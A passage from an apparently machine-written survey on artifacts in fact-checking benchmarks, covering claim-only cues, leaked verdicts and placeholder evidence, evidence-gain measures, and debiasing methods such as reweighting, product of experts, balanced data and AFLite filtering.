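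Schuster et al. and Sun et al. disagree about whether a label should reflect the evidence given with a claim or the claim's actual truth. Schuster et al. label the claim that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers REFUTED when it comes with the invented evidence about the Giants. By Sun et al.'s standard it is SUPPORTED, because the claim is true. A model that answers from memory therefore fails Schuster et al.'s test but passes Sun et al.'s.

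If the label describes the evidence, a model clearly shouldn't rely on its own knowledge. FEVER's annotators had to set theirs aside, and *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) prompts models to do the same when they check scientific claims. A system that presents evidence as the reason for its verdict misleads users if the verdict came from memory. Users can't check the model's memory, which may be out of date, as with the claim that Simona Halep never won Wimbledon.

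The case is weaker if the aim is to find out whether a claim is true. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) treat a model's knowledge as a resource, since searching takes time and can return irrelevant or misleading text. They test 18 methods for judging claims without evidence on nine datasets, including AVeriTeC. Vazhentsev and colleagues want to measure the same ability that Lu and Setiawan call leakage on this dataset.

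Discouraging a model from using what it already knows may also lower its accuracy. Deng and colleagues trained a model to answer NEI whenever they had removed the evidence. With the evidence in place, its accuracy was within about a point of an ordinarily fine-tuned model's on FEVER, SciFact and a set of COVID-19 claims, but on climate claims it was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Their tests contained no NEI claims, so answering NEI more often could only lower the model's accuracy.

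Anyone who wants to predict how a system will handle new claims has a reason to keep known claims out of a benchmark, even if they care only about truth. Lu and Setiawan use the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. In April 2020 Facebook removed posts that made this claim, and in May 2021 it allowed them again, after the idea had begun to receive serious attention. A model trained since then has learned from text about the reversal, which was not available to fact-checkers in April 2020. Its verdict may be better than theirs, but it is little evidence of how the model would judge a claim that appeared this morning.

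## When the evidence gives the label away

A large evidence gain means that the model gave the correct label a higher probability when it had the evidence as well as the claim. It may have done so without comparing the two, because evidence can also contain artifacts.

Suppose a dataset, like FEVER, has no evidence for its NEI claims and uses the words "no evidence" as filler. The three labels are equally frequent and the claims contain no cues to the label, so a claim-only model gives each label a probability of one third. A full-input model that uses only the filler gives NEI a probability of 1 for every NEI claim, a gain of 1.585 bits. For the other claims it can rule out NEI, so the probability of the correct label rises from one third to one half, a gain of 0.585 bits. The average gain is 0.918 bits, or 58% of the maximum, although the model uses no real evidence. The rule for suspect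 claims would flag none of these claims, because it flags only those that the claim-only model labels correctly with high confidence.

### Building the evidence for NEI claims

In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang tested what models learn from different kinds of NEI evidence. They made five versions of SciFact that differ only in the text paired with the NEI claims:

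- a placeholder, which is a short fixed marker in place of evidence
- a sentence from a predictable position in a document, with no bearing on the verdict
- an irrelevant passage about something else
- a near-miss, which a keyword search found because it shares many words with the claim, but which doesn't settle it
- a passage from a paper cited for the claim that doesn't settle it either

They trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each version and on three mixtures, then tested it on all five. Two people also read 250 of the near-misses and cited passages. In 10.8% of cases, the text did support or refute the claim, which is a milder form of the labelling problem in FEVER-NLI. Of the confirmed hard cases, 54 were in the test set.

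The table shows F1 for the NEI label on three kinds of evidence. The last column is recall, the share of the 54 checked cases that the model labelled NEI.

| NEI evidence in training | Placeholder | Near-miss | Cited passage | Checked cases (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Predictable position | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Irrelevant passage | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
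| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.691 |
| Cited passage | 0.768 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 0.679 |
| Mix of the first three | 0.989 | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.178 |
| Mix of near-miss and cited | 0.754 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.770 |
| Mix of all five | 0.903 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.915 |

The model trained on placeholders scored perfectly on placeholders and never answered NEI on near-misses or cited passages. RoBERTa and SciBERT (a version of BERT for scientific text) each did the same in all five training runs. Simple word-count classifiers trained on FEVER placeholders also fell from 1.000 on placeholders to 0.000 on near-misses. A model for HoVer, a dataset whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia pages, had the same drop when one of the necessary facts was missing.

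On the 54 checked cases, the placeholder-trained DeBERTa predicted SUPPORTED 87% of the time and REFUTED 13%. Its average probabilities were 0.54 for SUPPORTED, 0.45 for REFUTED and 0.013 for NEI. Qiu and colleagues call these predictions high-confidence errors, but the probabilities show high confidence only that the answer wasn't NEI.

The placeholder-trained model had probably learned to use length as a shortcut. The average lengths that Qiu and colleagues report imply that the evidence for supported and refuted claims has about 265 tokens, compared with two for a placeholder, 22 for a sentence from a predictable position and 225 for a near-miss. The model scored 0.947 on the predictable-position sentences, which it had never seen in training. It also recognised 90% of 114 separate human-checked NEI passages averaging 24 tokens. A model that treats any short text as NEI would produce this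 pattern. SciBERT recognised none of those 114 passages, so it may have learned to recognise the placeholder itself.

The usual way of calculating evidence gain, with cross-fitting, would not reveal this artifact. Every held-out part contains the same kind of NEI evidence as the training data, so the placeholder-trained model would seem to gain about 1.58 bits from the evidence on each NEI claim. The artifact becomes visible only when researchers score the model on evidence built in another way. On a near-miss, for example, an NEI probability of 0.013 gives a gain of −4.7 bits if the claim-only model gives NEI a probability of one third.

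Training on all five kinds gave the best results on the hard cases, better even than training on hard cases alone. This may be because the larger mixture had more examples. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model from 2024, on the same number of examples for each version (831), the advantage disappeared.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Placeholder | Near-miss and cited | Checked cases (recall) | F1 for REFUTED |
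|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Fine-tuned on placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Fine-tuned on near-miss and cited | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Fine-tuned on all five | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

Without fine-tuning, Qwen handled the hard cases well, partly because it answered NEI too often (45% of the time, when 34% of the examples were NEI). Fine-tuning on placeholders removed this ability in every run. PVI normally requires fine-tuning, so a model that reads evidence properly when prompted may stop doing so once researchers fine-tune it to measure the dataset. Its low score then correctly reflects what it learned from the dataset, but is weak evidence of how the prompted model would behave.

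### Verdicts written into the evidence

Datasets of collected claims often take their evidence from journalists' fact-checks of those claims, which also state the verdict. Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, removed these statements from 2,982 articles by the fact-checking site PolitiFact to make a benchmark called Politi-Fact-Only. One claim says that a photo shows a crash in Eminence, Indiana. The article reports that a photographer took it in Fort Worth, Texas, which is evidence. But it also says that the picture "is being mischaracterized" and that "this photo doesn't show it", and a model can infer the verdict from these phrases without comparing the two locations.

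The annotators deleted about 18% of the text overall. They removed 25% from articles on false claims but only 10% from articles on true ones, so even the amount of commentary was a clue to the label. The table shows macro F1 for systems using Llama 3.1 70B to choose among five labels from true to false. HiSS and RAV both break a claim into smaller questions, and RAV is Shukla and colleagues' own system.

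| System | Original articles | Verdicts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted directly | 57.2 | 31.6 |
| HiSS | 60.5 | 22.6 |
| RAV | 45.0 | 41.6 |
| RAV without any evidence | 22.4 | 26.5 |

The published paper gives the average fall in macro F1 as 11.39%, whereas an earlier version by Shukla and colleagues gave 22%. The published figure matches the average fall in percentage points over eight set-ups, from 40.1 to 28.7, which is a relative fall of 28%. One of the eight, RAV without evidence, rose by four points even though it never received the deleted text. Differences of this size may therefore be noise, including RAV's fall of 3.5 points, which Shukla and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. RAV may well still be less exposed to leaked verdicts, because the component that chooses its label receives answers to factual questions instead of the article.

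The drops for the other two systems are too large to be noise, but leaked verdicts may not fully explain them. The annotators also deleted comments that connect one fact to another, as well as conclusions that a reader could have drawn from the remaining text. Without these, a model has to do reasoning that the journalist had already done.

Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that some cues survived the deletions. In one example they print, the cleaned article about a John McCain claim rated mostly true still says that he overstates a problem "but not by much" and is on "pretty solid ground". Length is also a cue after cleaning. Articles on false and true claims originally had similar average lengths (788 and 760 tokens), but the cleaned ones average 590 and 682.

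Evidence collected from the web can also give the label away. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, count evidence as leaked if it relies on a fact-check of the same claim or contains information nobody had when the claim appeared. They count any mention of the fact-check, even a sentence like "We previously fact-checked similar claims", because some readers would take it as neutral and others as a hint that the claim is false. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that leaked evidence remains after researchers exclude the fact-check itself from the search results, because other organisations check the same claims and other sites repeat the verdicts.

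If the article raises the probability of the correct label from 0.35 to 0.99, the evidence gain is 1.50 bits, whether the model relied on the photographer in Fort Worth or on the phrase "this photo doesn't show it".

To help separate these cases, researchers could train a model on the evidence and labels without the claims and score it against the null model. Ordinary evidence should be of little use for predicting the label without a claim to compare it with. If the model still confidently predicts the correct label, the evidence probably contains a verdict, a placeholder or some other sign of how the dataset was made. This is the single-example counterpart of the exclusivity test by Zhang and colleagues.

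### Words shared by the claim and the evidence

Claim-only and evidence-only models cannot show whether a full-input model just counts the words that the claim and evidence share. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the overlap between claim and evidence in FEVER is 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted claims and 54% for NEI claims.

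Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, examined how much reasoning claim-verification datasets require. They took 30,400 examples from nine datasets in which a model decides whether a document supports a claim, and had GPT-4o-mini write out its reasoning for each. They kept the 24,100 explanations that reached the correct label, then read 1,000 of them and identified six kinds of reasoning. By far the most common was finding a passage that directly states or contradicts the claim. Step-by-step checking occurred in at most about 0.9% of examples in any dataset. However, one dataset of news summaries required combining several pieces of information in about half its examples.

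Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores mainly reflect the ability to find and match text. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the number of examples suggests. All the explanations come from one small 2024 model, and another model might have produced different ones. Discarding the 21% of examples where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label probably removed many of the harder ones, which would exaggerate the share of simple matching. The two also report 27,988 instances of direct matching, which is more than the number of explanations they kept, so the share of examples that involve direct matching is unclear.

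A written explanation may also differ from how a model reached its answer. Rao and Callison-Burch include an example from a small model they trained. The claim is that water boils at 100°C, and the document gives 212°F. The explanation states that 100°C equals 100°F, then that 100°C equals 212°F, and ends with the correct verdict.

Matching text is often the right way to verify a claim. In one example, the claim is about cleaning up before a medical procedure, and the document contains the same sentence word for word. A model that finds that sentence has verified the claim, though the example is easy. The shortcut is to answer "supported" whenever the words match, even if the document says something different. This was the small model's most common error, occurring on 5.3% of the examples.

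To find out how far shared words explain a high evidence gain, researchers can adapt the transformation that Ethayarajh and colleagues used on SNLI, where they kept only the words that occur in both texts. They would train one more model, h, on the claim and the words it shares with the evidence, W. The gain then splits into two parts:

evidence gain = ( log2 h[c, W](y) − log2 g_c[c](y) ) + ( log2 g′[c, E](y) − log2 h[c, W](y) )

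The information gained by adding the evidence to the claim is the sum of what the shared words add and what the rest of the evidence then adds. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.35 from the claim alone, 0.70 with the shared words added and 0.90 with all the evidence, the total gain is 1.363 bits, of which 1 bit comes from the shared words and 0.363 from the rest.

A large first part doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. If a claim gives a film's release year as 2001 and the evidence gives 2011, neither year is among the words the two texts share, which is a legitimate reason to doubt the claim. As with other transformations, the split is more reliable when averaged over many claims than for a single claim.

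### Swapping evidence and removing the decisive part

The swap test that Elazar and colleagues used on premises also works for evidence. When the evidence is replaced with text written for another claim, the correct label is nearly always NEI.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested four current open-weight models and a more elaborate system with several roles on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Given only unrelated evidence, the models and the system still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat all of these verdicts as errors, because a model may have learned the answer in training. The models mostly declined to answer when the evidence was unrelated, but some also declined when they had the proper evidence. With the proper evidence, a model with 27 billion parameters judged 156 claims correctly,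 compared with 186 for a smaller one from the same family, largely because the larger model declined more often.

Swapping in unrelated evidence would expose a model that relies on placeholders, which would predict SUPPORTED or REFUTED when it found no placeholder. It would also expose a model that relies on leaked verdicts, which would repeat whatever verdict the new text contained. It wouldn't expose a model that counts shared words, which could predict NEI simply because the new text shares few words with the claim. A near-miss, which shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it, is a better replacement for detecting this shortcut.

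Researchers should also check that the model gets the original pair right. Qiu and colleagues paired 114 claims once with evidence that settles them and once with evidence that doesn't. RoBERTa, trained on sentences from predictable positions, labelled all the insufficient passages NEI, but also nearly all the sufficient ones, so it got both right for only 0.9% of the claims. Qwen2.5-7B got both right for 53.5% without fine-tuning, 12.6% after training on placeholders and about 65% after training on either harder mixture.

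Removing the decisive part of the evidence is a stricter test, because the remaining text is still about the right subject. Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC. For claims that all three models had judged correctly, they deleted a sentence of the evidence or a smaller part, such as a date. Annotators then judged whether the remaining text still settled the claim.

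In 1,000 cases where all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient after a deletion, annotators found it insufficient in 430. This isn't an error rate for deletions in general, because Atanasova and colleagues selected equal numbers of cases where the models agreed that the evidence was sufficient, agreed that it wasn't, and disagreed. When all three models switched to NEI, the new label was correct in 972 of 1,000 cases. The models detected missing dates most often (63% of the time) and missing adverbs least often (21%).

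Atanasova and colleagues added examples with deleted evidence to the training data. BERT's F1 at recognising insufficient evidence on HoVer rose from 58.2 to 75.0, while its F1 on the ordinary test set rose only from 80.8 to 81.9. Models with similar standard test scores can therefore differ widely in how well they detect missing evidence.

A model that keeps its verdict after a deletion may be using the claim's wording, its own knowledge or a cue in the remaining evidence. If it changes its verdict, the deleted text mattered, but that text may have been a leaked verdict. Reading the text that matters most is the only way to tell. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, automate the search for it. They delete many random combinations of evidence sentences, record the model's predictions, and estimate how much each sentence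 contributed:

prediction ≈ baseline + sum of the contributions of the sentences

The baseline is the part of a prediction that no evidence sentence explains. It includes the effect of the claim but also the model's general preference for some labels, so it doesn't measure claim-only cues directly. For RoBERTa on AVeriTeC, the baseline was larger than the contribution of the evidence for every label. When that model predicted NEI, a single piece of evidence often contributed heavily, which is odd because NEI should mean that the evidence is insufficient. A sentence with a high contribution could be decisive evidence or a leaked verdict like "this photo doesn't show it". A person can usually tell which by reading the highest-ranked sentence for each claim.

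## What to do with the claims that are flagged

Once researchers have flagged the claims that a claim-only model judges correctly and confidently, they have four main ways to respond.

| Response | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report accuracy separately | How researchers present the scores | Training the models used for flagging |
| Rebalance | The claims and their evidence | People to find or write contrasting evidence |
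| Train against the cue | How a model learns | Often some accuracy on ordinary data |
| Filter | Which claims remain | Lost data and a higher share of wrong labels |

### Separate scores for flagged and unflagged claims

Researchers can keep every claim in the benchmark and report accuracy separately for flagged and unflagged claims. In a benchmark of 1,000 claims, 600 of them flagged, two models with the same total number of correct answers could still differ in accuracy on the 400 unflagged claims.

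| Model | 600 flagged claims | 400 unflagged claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 55% | 80.8% |
| B | 86% | 73% | 80.8% |

Model B is much better at the claims that need evidence, but the total score doesn't show this because most of the benchmark's claims are flagged.

In natural language inference, Gururangan and colleagues separated out the "hard" test examples, which a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) reports that BERT scored 90.5% on the whole SNLI test set and InferSent 84.2%, a gap of 6.3 points. On the hard examples, the models scored 80.5% and 68.9%, so the gap nearly doubled to 11.6 points.

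A model that scores lower on unflagged claims doesn't necessarily rely on cues. This group contains the claims whose wording suggests the wrong verdict and most of the mislabelled ones, so nearly every model will do worse on it. Comparing models within this group is more informative than comparing one model across the two groups. Two useful baselines are the claim-only model's accuracy on the unflagged claims and the majority-class accuracy of each group, which may differ because the groups may have different mixes of labels.

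Reporting scores on the flagged claims separately leaves the benchmark unchanged, so new overall scores remain comparable with old ones. But it doesn't make any claim a better test of whether a model uses the evidence.

### Evidence for both labels

Schuster and colleagues built the FEVER symmetric test set in 2019 to remove the advantage of reading only the claim. They took a FEVER claim and its evidence, then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state a contrary fact. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence makes four pairs.

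| Claim | Real evidence: he joined Plato's Academy in Athens | Invented evidence: he never visited Athens |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle spent time in Athens | SUPPORTED | REFUTED |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens | REFUTED | SUPPORTED |

A claim-only model receives the same input for both pairs in a row, so it gives the same answer twice and is right once. Its accuracy is exactly 50%, whatever cues or facts it has learned. "Did not" occurs once with each label, so it doesn't help predict the label. Each piece of evidence also occurs with both labels, so a model that receives only the evidence does no better.

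The same holds for probabilities. If a claim-only model gives SUPPORTED a probability of p, its average surprise over the two pairs is

−½ · ( log2 p + log2(1 − p) )

The average surprise is lowest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1 bit, the same as for a null model. If a claim-only model gives either label a probability of 0.9, its average surprise is 1.74 bits, so the PVI of the claim alone averages −0.74.

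The set has 956 pairs, made from 239 originals. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the labels in 94% of cases. The set has no NEI pairs, which Schuster and colleagues considered easy to generate, so it can't expose a model that identifies NEI claims by their placeholder evidence.

The 50% guarantee also depends on scoring all four pairs together. Schuster and colleagues report accuracy on the "generated" pairs, which seem to exclude the originals. A claim-only model that gets the original right gets exactly one of the other three right, so it could score as low as 33% on the generated pairs. Schuster and colleagues also chose the originals from pairs that NSMN, the leading system from FEVER's 2018 competition, had labelled correctly. A score in the fifties on the generated pairs may therefore reflect more use of evidence than a 50% baseline would suggest.

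#### VitaminC's use of Wikipedia revisions

Writing four-way sets by hand is slow. For VitaminC, Schuster and colleagues used the contrasting evidence that Wikipedia editors produce when they change a fact. They collected about 200 million revisions and trained a classifier to pick out about 305,000 edited sentences likely to contain a factual change. Annotators confirmed such a change in 107,056 of them.

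For each of these edits, an annotator wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another for which the reverse is true. For example, one edit replaced a statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with one calling this a superstition. The annotator wrote "Spayed animals gain weight" and "Weight gain in spayed animals is a superstitious myth." This method produced 325,724 claim-evidence pairs. Another 163,180 pairs come from FEVER claims with invented edits, made the same way as the symmetric set and with the same exact balance.

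The pairs from real edits are less balanced. Many edits only add or remove a detail without contradicting anything, and for these annotators wrote one claim instead of two and used NEI as the second label. Every claim still has one piece of supporting evidence, which keeps claim-only accuracy near 50%, but the wording may reveal whether the claim's other label is REFUTED or NEI.

The labels in the real part of the test set are 50% SUPPORTED, 29% REFUTED and 21% NEI, so a null model has an average surprise of 1.49 bits. Suppose a claim-only model could always rule out either REFUTED or NEI, but couldn't tell whether the remaining label or SUPPORTED was correct. It would give each of those two a probability of one half, for a surprise of 1 bit. The claim could therefore supply up to 0.49 bits without raising accuracy above 50%. Measuring the PVI of the claim alone would show whether it does.

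Relying on revisions also affects what the claims are about. In samples of 100 claims, Schuster and colleagues found that 48% of the claims from real edits were about quantities, compared with 9% of those from invented edits. About 15% of the claims from real edits concern COVID-19. A model can do well on such data by comparing numbers carefully, which is a real skill but only part of claim verification.

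### Training models to rely less on the claim

Researchers who have only a biased training set can change how much each example counts. Schuster and colleagues did this in 2019 by reweighting. They give each training claim i an extra weight α_i of zero or more, and calculate the weighted share of a phrase's occurrences that fall under each label:

share(w, l) = Σ (1 + α_i) over claims with phrase w and label l / Σ (1 + α_i) over all claims with w

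An optimiser then searches for weights α_i that minimise the largest share for each phrase, with a penalty for large weights. Training multiplies the loss on each claim i by 1 + α_i.

In the original data, 83% of occurrences of "did not" are in refuted claims. Reweighting lowered this to 35%, close to the third expected by chance. If 100 claims contain the phrase and only the 17 that aren't refuted receive extra weight, each of them has to count about nine times, and so would any wrong label among them. Reweighting works only on phrases, so it can't correct for implausible claims like "Mutiny on the Bounty is Dutch".

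#### Product of experts

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use a claim-only model instead of a list of phrases. Their product of experts works as follows:

1. The claim-only model reads the claim and gives each label l a probability b(l).
2. The main model reads the claim and the evidence and gives each label a probability m(l).
3. The two probabilities for each label are multiplied, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1: p(l) = b(l) · m(l) / Σ_k b(k) · m(k).
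4. The main model is trained to make p high for the correct label. This step doesn't change the claim-only model.
5. After training, researchers discard the claim-only model and use the main model alone.

Training raises the main model's score for the correct label with a strength proportional to 1 − p(y). Suppose the main model starts by giving each of three labels a probability of one third. If the claim-only model already gives the correct label 0.90, then 1 − p(y) is only 0.10, and the main model learns little from that claim. If the claim-only model gives the correct label 0.05 because a cue suggests the wrong label, 1 − p(y) is 0.95. If the claim-only model gives all three labels equal probability, 1 − p(y) is 0.67, the same as in ordinary training.

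If b is the claim-only model g_c and the product matches the predictions of a good full-input model g′, then m(l) is proportional to g′[c, E](l) / g_c[c](l). The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the evidence gain for label l, so the main model learns to rank the labels by evidence gain.

Training with a product of experts can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary data. Suppose a claim's wording alone gives probabilities of 0.80 for REFUTED and 0.10 for each of the other labels, and weak evidence changes these to 0.60 for REFUTED, 0.30 for SUPPORTED and 0.10 for NEI. A full-input model predicts REFUTED. The main model from a product of experts predicts SUPPORTED, because dividing the new probabilities by the old ones gives 0.75 for REFUTED, 3 for SUPPORTED and 1 for NEI. REFUTED is the better prediction on FEVER, where the cue holds, but SUPPORTED is better on data where the wording doesn't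 help predict the label.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tried debiased focal loss, which multiplies the main model's loss on each claim by (1 − b(y))², where b(y) is the probability that a claim-only model assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.90, the claim gets 1% of its normal weight.

#### What the corrections achieved

In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) replaced the claim-only model with a very small version of BERT that reads both the claim and the evidence. They expected a weak model to learn mainly the dataset's shortcuts, so nobody would have to identify these in advance. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent. Each correction should be compared with the uncorrected model from the same study.

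| Training method | Ordinary FEVER | Symmetric FEVER | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.2 | 58.3 | Schuster and colleagues |
| Reweighting | 84.6 | 61.6 | Schuster and colleagues |
| No correction | 86.0 | 56.5 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.1 | 64.0 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
| Product of experts, claim-only model | 86.5 | 66.3 | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
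| No correction | 85.6 | 55.1 | Sanh and colleagues |
| Product of experts, small BERT | 82.0 | 60.0 | Sanh and colleagues |
| The same, plus ordinary loss | 85.3 | 57.9 | Sanh and colleagues |

Most of the corrections gain accuracy on the symmetric set and lose some on ordinary FEVER, but sources disagree on whether the most successful one, the claim-only product of experts, loses any. Sanh and colleagues list it at 84.5% on ordinary FEVER and 66.3% on the symmetric set, compared with 85.6% and 55.1% for their own uncorrected BERT. The original paper, by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, reports 86.5% on ordinary FEVER, a slight improvement. The figures that Sanh and colleagues quote for reweighting also differ from those in the original reweighting paper, so the original figures are probably safer to use.

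Using a model that reads the evidence to represent the shortcuts is risky, because it may also learn the task itself. When Sanh and colleagues used a larger model this way on MultiNLI, the main model's ordinary accuracy fell to 28%, below chance for three labels. A claim-only model can't learn to compare the claim with the evidence. *Guide the Learner* (2023) found that replacing the small BERT with a claim-only model on FEVER substantially improved results on the symmetric set.

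Later gains have been modest. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) trains a separate biased model for each label and reaches 85.6% on ordinary FEVER and 68.1% on the symmetric set. The side effect reported in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) suggests that a model can give better answers and still retain the cue.

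#### Adding balanced examples

Training on extra data seems to work better than changing the loss. Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned FEVER-trained models on about 700 symmetric pairs and tested them on others. They used a later release of the symmetric set, so their scores aren't comparable with those above. BERT rose from 74.8% to 87.1% on the symmetric pairs but fell from 86.9% to 78.8% on FEVER, partly because the new pairs included no NEI examples. With elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the original task, BERT scored 85.1% on the symmetric pairs and 82.2% on FEVER.

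Simply mixing the 700 pairs into FEVER's training data did not lower accuracy on FEVER. BERT's stayed at 86.9%, and its symmetric accuracy rose to 79.2%. RoBERTa's symmetric accuracy rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, only 2.6 points less than with further training using elastic weight consolidation. Thorne and Vlachos call the improvements from mixing modest, but RoBERTa's result looks like the best trade-off in their table.

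VitaminC provides such examples on a larger scale. Adding it to FEVER's training data raised ALBERT-base's accuracy on the symmetric set from 81.2% to 91.6% and lowered its accuracy on FEVER by less than a percentage point. Some of the improvement may come from VitaminC's similarity to the symmetric set, since annotators wrote its invented edits by the same method.

### Removing claims by score

Filtering out flagged claims can create a new cue. If 83 of 100 claims with "did not" are refuted and a filter removes those 83, none of the remaining 17 is refuted. A model trained on the filtered data can learn that "did not" signals a claim that isn't refuted, and a model that learned the old cue elsewhere will misclassify all 17.

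The AFLite algorithm reduces this problem by filtering in rounds. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) analyse it in detail in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. For SNLI, they fine-tuned a language model on a tenth of the data and used it to turn each of the other examples into a list of numbers. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the remaining data. An example's predictability score is the share of correct labels it gets from classifiers that weren't trained on it. They removed up to 10,000 of the examples with scores of at least 0.75, then trained new classifiers on what was left. They stopped when fewer than 10,000 examples scored that high.

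The results depended heavily on the model that supplied the numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after filtering SNLI.

| Who answers | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM and GloVe | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
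| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Filtering with RoBERTa reduced the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000 and lowered hypothesis-only accuracy to 48.5%. Training on a random 92,000 examples left that accuracy at 70.4%, so the fall to 48.5% comes from the choice of examples.

The fall in human accuracy suggests that AFLite also removed sound examples. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may remove genuinely easy ones. For example, it removed one with the hypothesis "A man smiles" and a premise about a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand. A reader needs the premise to know that the hypothesis follows. AFLite's classifiers use both sentences, so they can't distinguish an example that is easy with the premise from one that doesn't need it. AFLite also changed the mix of labels, leaving many more neutral examples than contradictions.

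#### Filtered test sets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted AFLite to filter only test data and ran it with 18 models on four datasets. When they filtered MultiNLI with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, though most had scored between 80% and 90% before. The ranking of the models changed depending on which one was used to filter. A model also did especially badly when the filter was built on the same pretrained model, so a benchmark's designers could put a competitor's model at a disadvantage by filtering with it.

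Phang and colleagues also found that AFLite keeps a disproportionate share of the examples on which annotators disagreed. It probably keeps mislabelled examples too, because a wrong label makes an example look hard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are mislabelled and a filter removes 600 correctly labelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 12.5%, and a perfect model's accuracy falls from 95% to 87.5%.

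#### Selecting training data by PVI

In *Quality over Quantity*, Chen and Zhou (2025) use PVI to shrink training sets. They scored three Chinese natural language inference datasets with a version of BERT and a null model, removed the examples with the highest scores, and trained a new model on the rest. The table shows the new model's test accuracy in percent.

| Share removed | OCNLI | CMNLI | CINLI |
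|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 80.0 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 68.9 | 79.9 | 91.3 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 79.0 | 89.0 |
| 50% | 49.4 | 62.0 | 77.7 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 17.3 | 48.7 |

Chen and Zhou conclude that removing 10% to 30% of the data lowers scores by at most 0.76 points, but the OCNLI score fell by seven points at 30%. With 90% removed, a model scored 17%. Guessing would score about 33%, because the three labels are nearly equally common, so the model had learned something systematically wrong. The hardest tenth of the data probably contains many wrong labels and many examples where the usual patterns lead to the wrong label. Chen and Zhou also scored examples with a model that had trained on them, so those scores partly reflect memorisation.

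Filtering also changed the mix of labels. On CINLI, the null model's accuracy rose from 29% to 65% after filtering removed half of the data, so one label had become much more common than the others. When Chen and Zhou removed equal proportions of each label, the null model's accuracy stayed near a third.

Their method doesn't test whether a model needs the premise to classify an example. They suggest that high-scoring examples may contain artifacts, but ordinary PVI is also high when a model uses both texts properly. To find claims that a model can judge without evidence, researchers would have to calculate PVI from the claim alone.

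In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) avoid some of these problems by filtering out claims with either very high or very low confidence scores. They scored pairs of claim and evidence from 14 datasets with MiniCheck-7B and kept those where its confidence in the recorded label was between 0.3 and 0.8. The upper limit removes easy claims, and the lower one removes many that are probably mislabelled, though also some that are sound but difficult. They then selected equal numbers of supported and refuted claims and drew on each source in proportion to the square root of its size, so a source with 100 times as many claims as another contributes only ten times as many. But MiniCheck uses the evidence, so this filter doesn't identify claims that can be judged without evidence either.

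### Test sets, training sets and new datasets

For an existing test set, the best starting point is to report results on the flagged claims separately, because this takes little work and keeps every claim. Any annotation budget is better spent on writing contrasting evidence for some of the flagged claims than on replacing them. Those claims can then be used to test whether a model changes its verdict when the evidence changes. Filtering a test set is hard to justify. Anyone who does it should also publish the unfiltered scores, choose a scoring model unrelated to the models being compared, and have people check the labels of the remaining claims.

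Mixing balanced examples into a training set has the best record, and a few hundred can be enough to help. A product of experts with a claim-only model is a reasonable alternative if no such examples exist for the language or subject. Removing the flagged claims is less attractive, since a model can still learn from them how evidence supports or refutes a claim. Researchers need a balanced test set to judge any of these methods, because a model can score well on an ordinary development set by using the cue.

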